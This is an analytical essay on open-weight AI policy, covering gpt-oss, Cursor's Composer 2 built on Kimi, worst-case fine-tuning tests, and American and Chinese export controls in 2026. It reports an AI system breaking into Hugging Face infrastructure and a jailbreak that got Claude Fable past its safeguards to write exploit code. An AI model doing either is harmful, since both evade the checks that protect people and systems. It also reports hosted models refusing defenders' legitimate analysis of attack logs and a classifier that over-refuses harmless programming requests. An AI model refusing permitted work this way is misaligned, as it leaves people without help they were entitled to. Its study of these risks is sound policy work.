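On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone who wants to learn from gpt-oss can download it, whereas a company distilling a hosted model has access only to its outputs. A year later, after several strong Chinese releases, American companies and politicians were arguing over whether the government should restrict open-weight models.

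### What released weights add

The main thing a developer gains from released weights is a starting point. Suppose a developer fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b on as many examples as DeepSeek used to teach Qwen to reason, 4.3 billion tokens, and goes through them three times. The model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.13 billion are active for any one token. By the 6ND rule, the fine-tuning takes

C = 6 × (5.13 × 10⁹) × (1.29 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

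According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million H100-hours. The table compares the cost of the two at two dollars per chip-hour. The second row uses the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, and the third uses a tenth of that speed because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently.

| | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of gpt-oss-120b | 2,100,000 | $4.2 million |
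| Fine-tuning at Meta's speed | 280 | $550 |
| Fine-tuning at a tenth of that speed | 2,800 | $5,500 |

Even in the slower case, fine-tuning costs less than a seven-hundredth as much as the original run.

The chips also need enough memory to hold the model while they adjust it. A common way of training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so adjusting every weight of gpt-oss-120b takes about 1.9 terabytes, or the memory of 24 H100s. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 560 H100s. Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators just to run K3. A small group can reduce the memory it needs by leaving the released weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones, but most people who could legally download the largest open-weight models still lack the hardware to train them.

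Released weights also provide a free teacher for distillation, and gpt-oss shows all of its reasoning, which o1 did not. At its most thorough setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 80% on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than o1. So eleven months after OpenAI announced o1, anyone with one 80-gigabyte GPU could run a comparable teacher.

A technical report published with a model's weights may also help others learn how to train models, though companies differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI describes the design of gpt-oss in detail, including the 128 experts in each layer of the larger model, four of which process each token. But it gives the amount of training data only as "trillions of tokens" and describes the reinforcement learning as similar to o3's. A rival could learn much more about training from DeepSeek's reports.

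### A programming model built on Kimi

Some developers do far more than a few hundred chip-hours of extra training. In March 2026, the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its programming tool, Cursor. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters. They continued pre-training it on a large collection of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close copy of the environment Cursor's customers use. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software, a score Cursor called comparable to those of the best systems.

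Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the final model's training compute, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Composer 2.5, released in May, used the same base, and Cursor's own share rose to 85% (handyai, *Model Drop*, 2026). Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of programming agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

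For the first model, Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base, and for the second, nearly six times as much. A company that could pay for this could probably have paid for pre-training too. The weights mainly spared Cursor from needing the time and know-how to pre-train a good trillion-parameter model. A company can buy compute more quickly than it can build an experienced pre-training team, so open weights may matter a great deal even to developers with money.

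Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. A developer found a reference to Kimi in an internal label, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the omission. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot responded that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. A regulator would have trouble finding out which products were built on a particular model if their makers did not disclose it.

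### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how often the version they planned to release refused unsafe requests. But an attacker can change a model after downloading it, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They therefore used OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods to make private copies of gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

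The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the ability to train such a model from scratch. That minimum is about a quarter of what the original training run cost, so the attacker lacks the know-how to train from scratch as much as the money.

The study tested whether such a model would reach the level OpenAI calls "High", and whether it would be more capable than models already available. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful additional help in creating known biological threats. The team compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's hosted o3, which the company had judged below High in both fields. In biology, it also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: an updated DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

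| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Clearly better on one test, similar or slightly better on the others |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Professional-level hacking competitions | Worse | No comparison |
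| Simulated computer networks | Both at 0% without hints | No comparison |

The fine-tuned model did well on written biology questions but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training hardly improved its hacking. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

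OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might make people slightly more capable in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The case for releasing gpt-oss rested largely on its marginal risk, the danger it would add to that of models people could already download. OpenAI's comparison with those models probably overstated this risk, because OpenAI did not give them the same extra training it gave gpt-oss. But the researchers may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because they used small data sets and simple tools and did not try restoring the material that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, although it had outside experts review the method.

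A larger problem arises if every developer reasons this way. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best existing one on a test of dangerous capabilities. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and advised developers to also consider absolute risk, meaning what a person could do with the model regardless of what else is available.

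Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they had tested was well below the High level for hacking. Thirteen months later, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. With Z.ai's model already available, another developer could have released a model with the same ability and called its marginal risk small.

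OpenAI's study also does not measure how much gpt-oss helps other developers train models, either as a base to build on or as a teacher. The researchers left out the company's third risk category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold there. A model that adds little to what an attacker can do directly might still save months of work for a developer trying to catch up.

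### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the amount of several ordinary biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full biology data sets. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, so the halving had little effect. The researchers saw a possible benefit in this, since an attacker might also gain little from adding more biology data.

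Stricter filtering has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after 300 million tokens of further training on it, and the filtering did not reduce their performance in other areas. But they could still use dangerous information supplied by a user or search tool. By the 6ND rule, that further training takes only about nine H100-hours, so the experiment does not show how well the filtering would withstand an attacker who could spend $1 million.

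Another approach is modular training, in which the developer confines a type of knowledge to one part of the network. The developer can delete that part before publishing the weights, or keep it for vetted users. Anthropic has worked on this with the company AE Studio. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Igor Shilov and colleagues, describes a related experiment in which a small model was trained this way. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge that a standard unlearning method had removed from a finished model. This slows an attack without preventing it, and the method may work differently in large models.

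Both approaches work better against biological attacks than against hacking. A biological attack depends partly on specialised facts, which a developer can leave out of a model without making it much worse at other things. Hacking depends largely on the general skill at programming and long tasks that customers want. Removing one area of knowledge also leaves the rest of the model useful as a starting point for training. Neither approach affects models from developers who choose not to use it.

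### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, reports suggested that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights in general. They argued that open-weight models let businesses and universities build on advanced AI without training it from scratch, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

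The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix weaknesses in an open model.

Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes its weights. Amodei also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thought a ban on business use would not stop them, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

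Instead, Amodei called for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Models from most start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would have to apply worldwide, including in China. Amodei thought this was possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

The two sides mainly disagreed about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology, where someone might make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccination campaign takes years. The signatories have a better case in computer security. In July 2026, an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with AI, the hosted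 models they tried first refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. The staff finished the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites this case to argue that safeguards on closed models can themselves create security problems. The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but weaker evidence that everybody should have one, because a hosted provider could give identified emergency teams access with fewer restrictions. The intruder was also an experimental system from a closed developer, OpenAI, which was testing it with reduced safeguards.

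Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests could amount to a ban on the most dangerous open-weight models, though one based on evidence about each model. If a test found a model too dangerous and its developer couldn't build in lasting safeguards, the only effective remedy would be not to publish it.

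### The House report

Since April, two committees of the House of Representatives had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November. They compared open-weight models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, but Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. The chairs thought models would be even harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

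The chairs used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard list of the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Congress was already considering a similar bill, which would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

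These measures could make American companies less dependent on China, and a list of components would have revealed where Composer 2 came from. But the measures would not limit the spread of training ability, because a foreign group could still download every Chinese model, and a successful American programme would give it more good models to start from. The chairs want the United States to compete in open weights, while anyone worried about proliferation would want all countries to release fewer dangerous models.

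### Whom withholding delays

A common defence of open release is that withholding a model matters only if nobody else releases an equally capable one. Commey offers a way to test this by asking whom withholding delays. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get, and from defenders, who protect their own and other people's systems.

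If a developer withholds a model, others may still obtain an equal one by training it, copying it, stealing it or waiting for another release. Suppose a group succeeds at a constant rate of λ per year. Its average wait is then 1/λ years, and its chance of still lacking such a model after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release therefore raises the group's expected ability at that time by

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

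where q is how useful the model is to the group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates. The last column applies the same rates to a case in which another developer publishes an equal model after six months.

| Group | Rate per year (λ) | Chance of still lacking an equal after one year | Average wait | Average wait if an equal comes out after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 39% | 12.6 months | 4.8 months |
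| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 17.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 100% | No limit | 6 months |

At these rates, withholding a model delays defenders longer than it delays the most capable attackers. It delays opportunistic attackers longest of all, which is the best reason to withhold it. Nobody has measured the real rates, and they probably differ between fields. If a model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, releasing it gives more help to whichever group would have waited longer. If it is much more useful to attackers, as Amodei fears in biology, releasing it can help attackers more than defenders even when the attackers would soon have had an equally capable model.

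The defence works well when an equal model is already available, as was roughly the case with gpt-oss, because withholding then delays no one. It is much weaker when a developer only expects a rival to publish an equal model later. If the rival takes six months, withholding still delays all three groups by about five or six months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, so a leading developer that withholds a new ability can expect to gain some time, though not much.

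Commey's model also assumes that the developer's actions don't affect the rates. In practice, a release gives other developers a better model to build on and distill from, which helps them build the next model sooner, so withholding one model may also delay the next. This strengthens the case for holding back a model that is well ahead of its open rivals, but adds little to the case against releasing another model like gpt-oss.

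To compare policies, Commey also counts the benefits of access, the harm from casual misuse and the harm of being unable to recall a model. The comparison covers controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards were best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey used narrower or wider ranges of assumptions, the share for controlled access varied from 8% to 32%. In the main set, that share rose from 2.5% where casual misuse was least harmful to 38% where it was most harmful. A government would therefore do better to estimate the harm from casual misuse of a particular model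 than to take a general position on openness.

### Moving use out of sight

Another objection is that restrictions drive people to places where nobody can watch them. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people without approved access will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips. For example, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

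Gomes also points out that most countries can't train a frontier model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. For the rest, downloading a small open-weight model may be the only way to use AI without sending data abroad. A ban on such models would make these countries more dependent on American or Chinese providers.

The evidence for the first point is indirect. Smuggling shows that people evade chip controls, and the survey concerned employers' rules about tools that are mostly hosted. Neither is evidence of what people would do if a developer kept a model's weights private. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, others already can't see how they use it, so moving that person to a hosted service would make misuse easier to notice. The objection is more convincing against bans on using models that have already been published. A company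 that wanted to keep using a banned Chinese model could hide the model's origin, and regulators would know less than they do now.

Gomes would prefer to allow open weights but build checks into the chips that run them. The chips could record large training runs or block work that an authority had not approved. This would remove the need to control copies of the weights. However, millions of existing chips have no such checks, and small fine-tuning runs would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. The checks could also let governments watch what people do on their own computers.

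### Release in tiers

Most of these arguments concern how capable a model is and how soon others will match it, so one rule for all open weights makes little sense. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release, with each model as open as its demonstrated safety allows. Developers would have to provide credible evidence that they had reduced a model's risks before they could publish its weights. Expert bodies would set the thresholds and assess the models, and governments would enforce the rules and prepare for misuse.

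One company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and licences do little to prevent misuse afterwards. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, which researchers allegedly adapted for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence forbade it. They also warn that fine-tuning a model for harmless reasons can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

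Tiers based only on marginal risk would allow the gradual increase in risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about, so at least the highest tier would need a limit on absolute risk. For models below that limit, a regulator could require a period of hosted use before publication. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted model for 11 days before publishing its weights, and OpenAI took about nine months to release the largest version of GPT-2. A few months would give testers time to fine-tune the model as an attacker might, and they could still stop the release if they found a serious problem.

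Researchers and small companies would have to wait, and a developer outside the system could publish an equally capable model first. A country acting alone should therefore keep the waiting period shorter than the time it expects a foreign developer to take to release a comparable model. A longer period would require agreement from the other countries whose developers can train such models, above all China.

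## American and Chinese export limits on models in 2026

The United States and China both have export laws that let officials restrict exports of a technology without new legislation. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export law to cut foreigners off from two hosted models made by Anthropic. In October, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which would affect whether Chinese developers can publish their models' weights.

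### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the company now needed a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

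The letter applied immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. Blocking foreign sign-ups would not have been enough, because many businesses had built Anthropic's models into their own software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through such software without logging in to Anthropic.

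Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers jailbroke Fable, meaning they got around its safeguards, and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that exploited a vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

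Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models.

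### When access counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. Under the export regulations, BIS, the department's export control bureau, can use these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. BIS had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls on a particular frontier model.

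The letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence and a law on emerging technologies. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd choice. It applies to users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered citizens of every country and named no military use. The law on emerging technologies requires Commerce to consult other agencies and notify the public. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had done so, and whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability.

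The broader difficulty is that the deemed export rule fits hosted models poorly. Under the rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This suits the case of an engineer who studies confidential designs in California and could take the knowledge home, but someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers. Tech Policy Press, an online journal, points out that access to the model's capability crosses the border while the weights stay on American servers.

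Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control. They differ in their legal basis and in how they affect other developers' ability to train models:

| Controlled item | Whom the control reaches | Legal basis | Effect on training ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who might receive them | Strongest, because the weights are the technology itself | Keeps others from running the model or training it further |
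| Dangerous answers | Users who ask for information needed to make or use controlled items | Arguable | Little |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Weakest, because export rules have not traditionally covered software used over the internet | Hinders distillation |

Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not just the answers that there is a reasonable case for controlling. Just Security, a journal on national security law, gives the example of a user in a restricted country who asks an American model for missile guidance code.

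Commerce could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to a release of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good reading of the regulations, but distillation is a more serious policy problem. Reconstructing source code is slow, whereas DeepSeek turned an ordinary open-weight model into a good reasoner with a few thousand dollars' worth of fine-tuning.

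Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, the company argues that no law the government could plausibly cite gave it the power to issue the directive. The House also seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. Rozenshtein notes that it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because export controls had not traditionally applied to such use.

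### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department first relaxed the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

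Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It succeeds in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless programming requests than before. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. The government had gained influence over Anthropic's future releases without publishing any standard that other developers could follow. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models but wants Congress to define it in a transparent process.

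The directive probably did little to keep foreign developers from training powerful models. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. Anthropic attributed to Alibaba a campaign of 640,000 exchanges a day. A developer collecting answers at that pace would have lost about 11.5 million exchanges, but it could have used Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which stayed on sale.

A longer ban could do more damage to American training. AI systems now do part of AI research, so a company whose foreign researchers cannot use its best model will develop the next one more slowly. Rozenshtein warns that even a control on weights alone could exclude some of the people best able to fix a model's problems, and would make it hard for American companies to hire foreign talent.

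### Weights that are already public

The Commerce Department could shut down Fable 5 with one letter because one company ran it, but nobody can order every person with a copy of a published model to delete it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

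American law also largely does not restrict published weights. The export regulations exempt widely distributed software, and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, this exemption might even have protected Fable 5. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled certain closed weights under a new category, 4E091, but excluded published ones, as Gomes notes. A developer could therefore have avoided the rule by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, so the control list has no such category for weights today.

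The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and promised customers borderless access. A day later, according to the American law and national security site Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither had enough time to train its model in response to the directive, but the directive gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer a model that no government can switch off. If more of them choose open weights, more developers will have an incentive to publish them, and more people will have a model they can train further. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accepts that an export control can gain some time, but argues that it works only on something that exists in one place.

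The best time to control a model's weights is before publication, when they exist in one place or a few. Governments can require a licence for publication, and the weights can be protected from theft. After publication, a government can still control the chips. Chip controls matter for a model as large as Kimi K3, which most people lack the hardware to run or fine-tune, but they matter very little for a model that runs on one GPU.

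The government can also pressure companies, such as the websites that distribute weights, the cloud providers that run them and the original developer. In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. Being listed would make it harder for a company to produce its next model, but would not affect existing copies of its earlier ones.

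### Whether a ban could work

Some American officials went further in July and suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models themselves. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on whether the ban applies to publishing, distributing or using the models.

An American ban on publishing model weights would bind American developers, who have offices and assets in the United States, but not Chinese ones. A ban on distribution would quickly remove the weights from the main American websites but would not stop copying elsewhere. Small models fit on a memory stick. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at half a byte each, as in some compressed formats, it would take up 1.4 terabytes and download in about three hours at one gigabit per second.

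A ban on use would work mainly against established companies, which have to answer to auditors and courts. Even these companies could avoid disclosing which model they had used, as Cursor did at first with Composer 2. A Just Security essay on open-source models predicts that partial restrictions of this kind would be easy to evade and would reduce American innovation and influence.

A ban could still deter people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. It would work best before the model's release, when there are no copies to find. Once a model has been public for months, a ban mostly takes it away from law-abiding companies and researchers, while a group planning to train it for an attack can keep the copy it has.

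### Licensing weights and free speech

Requiring a licence to publish weights would avoid the problem of recalling them after release, but might conflict with the First Amendment to the American constitution, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that prevent publication. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. It still classes restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

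The argument against First Amendment protection is that nobody reads weights. They are billions of numbers that training software found, and their purpose is to make a computer do something. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about files for 3D-printed guns that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, and that courts must examine the facts of each case. The argument for protection is that researchers publish weights to communicate their results to other researchers, who study them. An appeals panel accepted a similar argument for protecting encryption software in Daniel Bernstein's case in 1999.

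*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court imposed such protections on film censorship in 1965, requiring censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to stop a film, and prove that the law allowed them to. A licensing system for weights could similarly give the regulator a deadline, make it publish its criteria, and require a judge's approval for a lasting ban.

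Lutnick's letter met none of these standards, since it gave no reasons and applied "until further notice". But a regulator with a short deadline, such as two weeks, would sometimes approve a dangerous model. Requiring a period of hosted use before publication would allow much of the testing to happen before those two weeks begin.

If Mark and Scher are right, the United States could restrict finished models more easily than the knowledge of how to train them. A licence requirement could then keep a small group from downloading a powerful model, but the developer could still publish a paper that helps a larger company train its own.

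Sanctions law might not avoid these problems. The law that presidents use for most sanctions prohibits controls on "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech has already argued that the term covers Fable and its answers. Someone who wanted to download Chinese weights could make a similar argument.

### The July meetings in Beijing

China's government had a different reason to reconsider open weights. Chinese developers were publishing some of the strongest downloadable models, which gave foreign rivals the benefit of their work. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

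TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that, in talks that also covered finished models, Chinese officials asked whether foreign manufacturers such as TSMC should be allowed to make advanced chips from Chinese designs. They also considered closer oversight of foreign takeovers of Chinese companies that develop strategic technologies.

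On 17 July, a day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called for more openness in AI at a conference in Shanghai. Some observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi also called for security, control and safeguards against losing control of AI. Xi's phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

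Webster writes that releasing open weights brings Chinese developers attention, investment and staff, puts Chinese technology into products around the world, and undercuts expensive American models. Chinese developers also have too few chips to both train new models and serve many users, and publishing weights lets customers run the models on their own chips. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to release open weights, contrary to the aim of those who support the controls in order to limit the spread of powerful models.

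### The draft of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 14 to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, describes several of them, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds the two on hacking. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's exemptions.

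| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; AI agents for defence, core government work or critical information systems; generation of malicious code |
| Restricted, with a licence | Design of AI chips with stacked components; discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Simplified licence | Exports of open-source technology; computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad |
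| Outside the controls | Use from abroad through websites, apps and programming interfaces; technology already public through open-source release or academic papers |

A Chinese industry researcher told *Global Times* that "core" large models are on the prohibited list and "important" ones are on the restricted list. How much the draft restricts open release will depend largely on how officials apply these terms.

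China's exemption for public technology covers models that are already available, such as DeepSeek-V4, but a new model is not public until its developer publishes it. The simplified licence seems to be meant for that first release. The American exemption is broader, because no licence category covers the weights of an unpublished model and a developer can release them without a licence.

While the ministries consider comments on the draft, which they accepted until 15 November, exporters must register certain transfers. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said this requirement applied immediately, even to exports already under way, but that being on the restricted list would usually not mean a ban. On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek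 and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration therefore does not yet seem to be much of an obstacle, though the government learns of planned releases early enough to stop one.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry has called the revision routine and denied that it targets any country. The ministry also wants to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. This fits Webster's suggestion in August that cyber threats to China's own interests might one day lead Beijing to oppose open release. Webster thought concern about dissidents was a much less likely reason, since the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach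 many people.

A government that wants to stop dangerous releases may still fail to recognise them. CNAS warns that officials lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that an open model which passes a badly designed test will spread around the world. Officials cannot undo that spread by revoking the licence, whereas they can reverse a wrongful refusal, even if the developer loses some months and customers in the meantime.

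### What each government can stop

The American directive and the Chinese draft treat hosted models and weights in nearly opposite ways.

| | American directive | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Unpublished letter to one company, effective at once | Public list, open for comment |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | Needed a licence | Exempt |
| New open-weight release | Not covered | Registration now, simplified licence later |
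| Weights already public | Not covered | Exempt |
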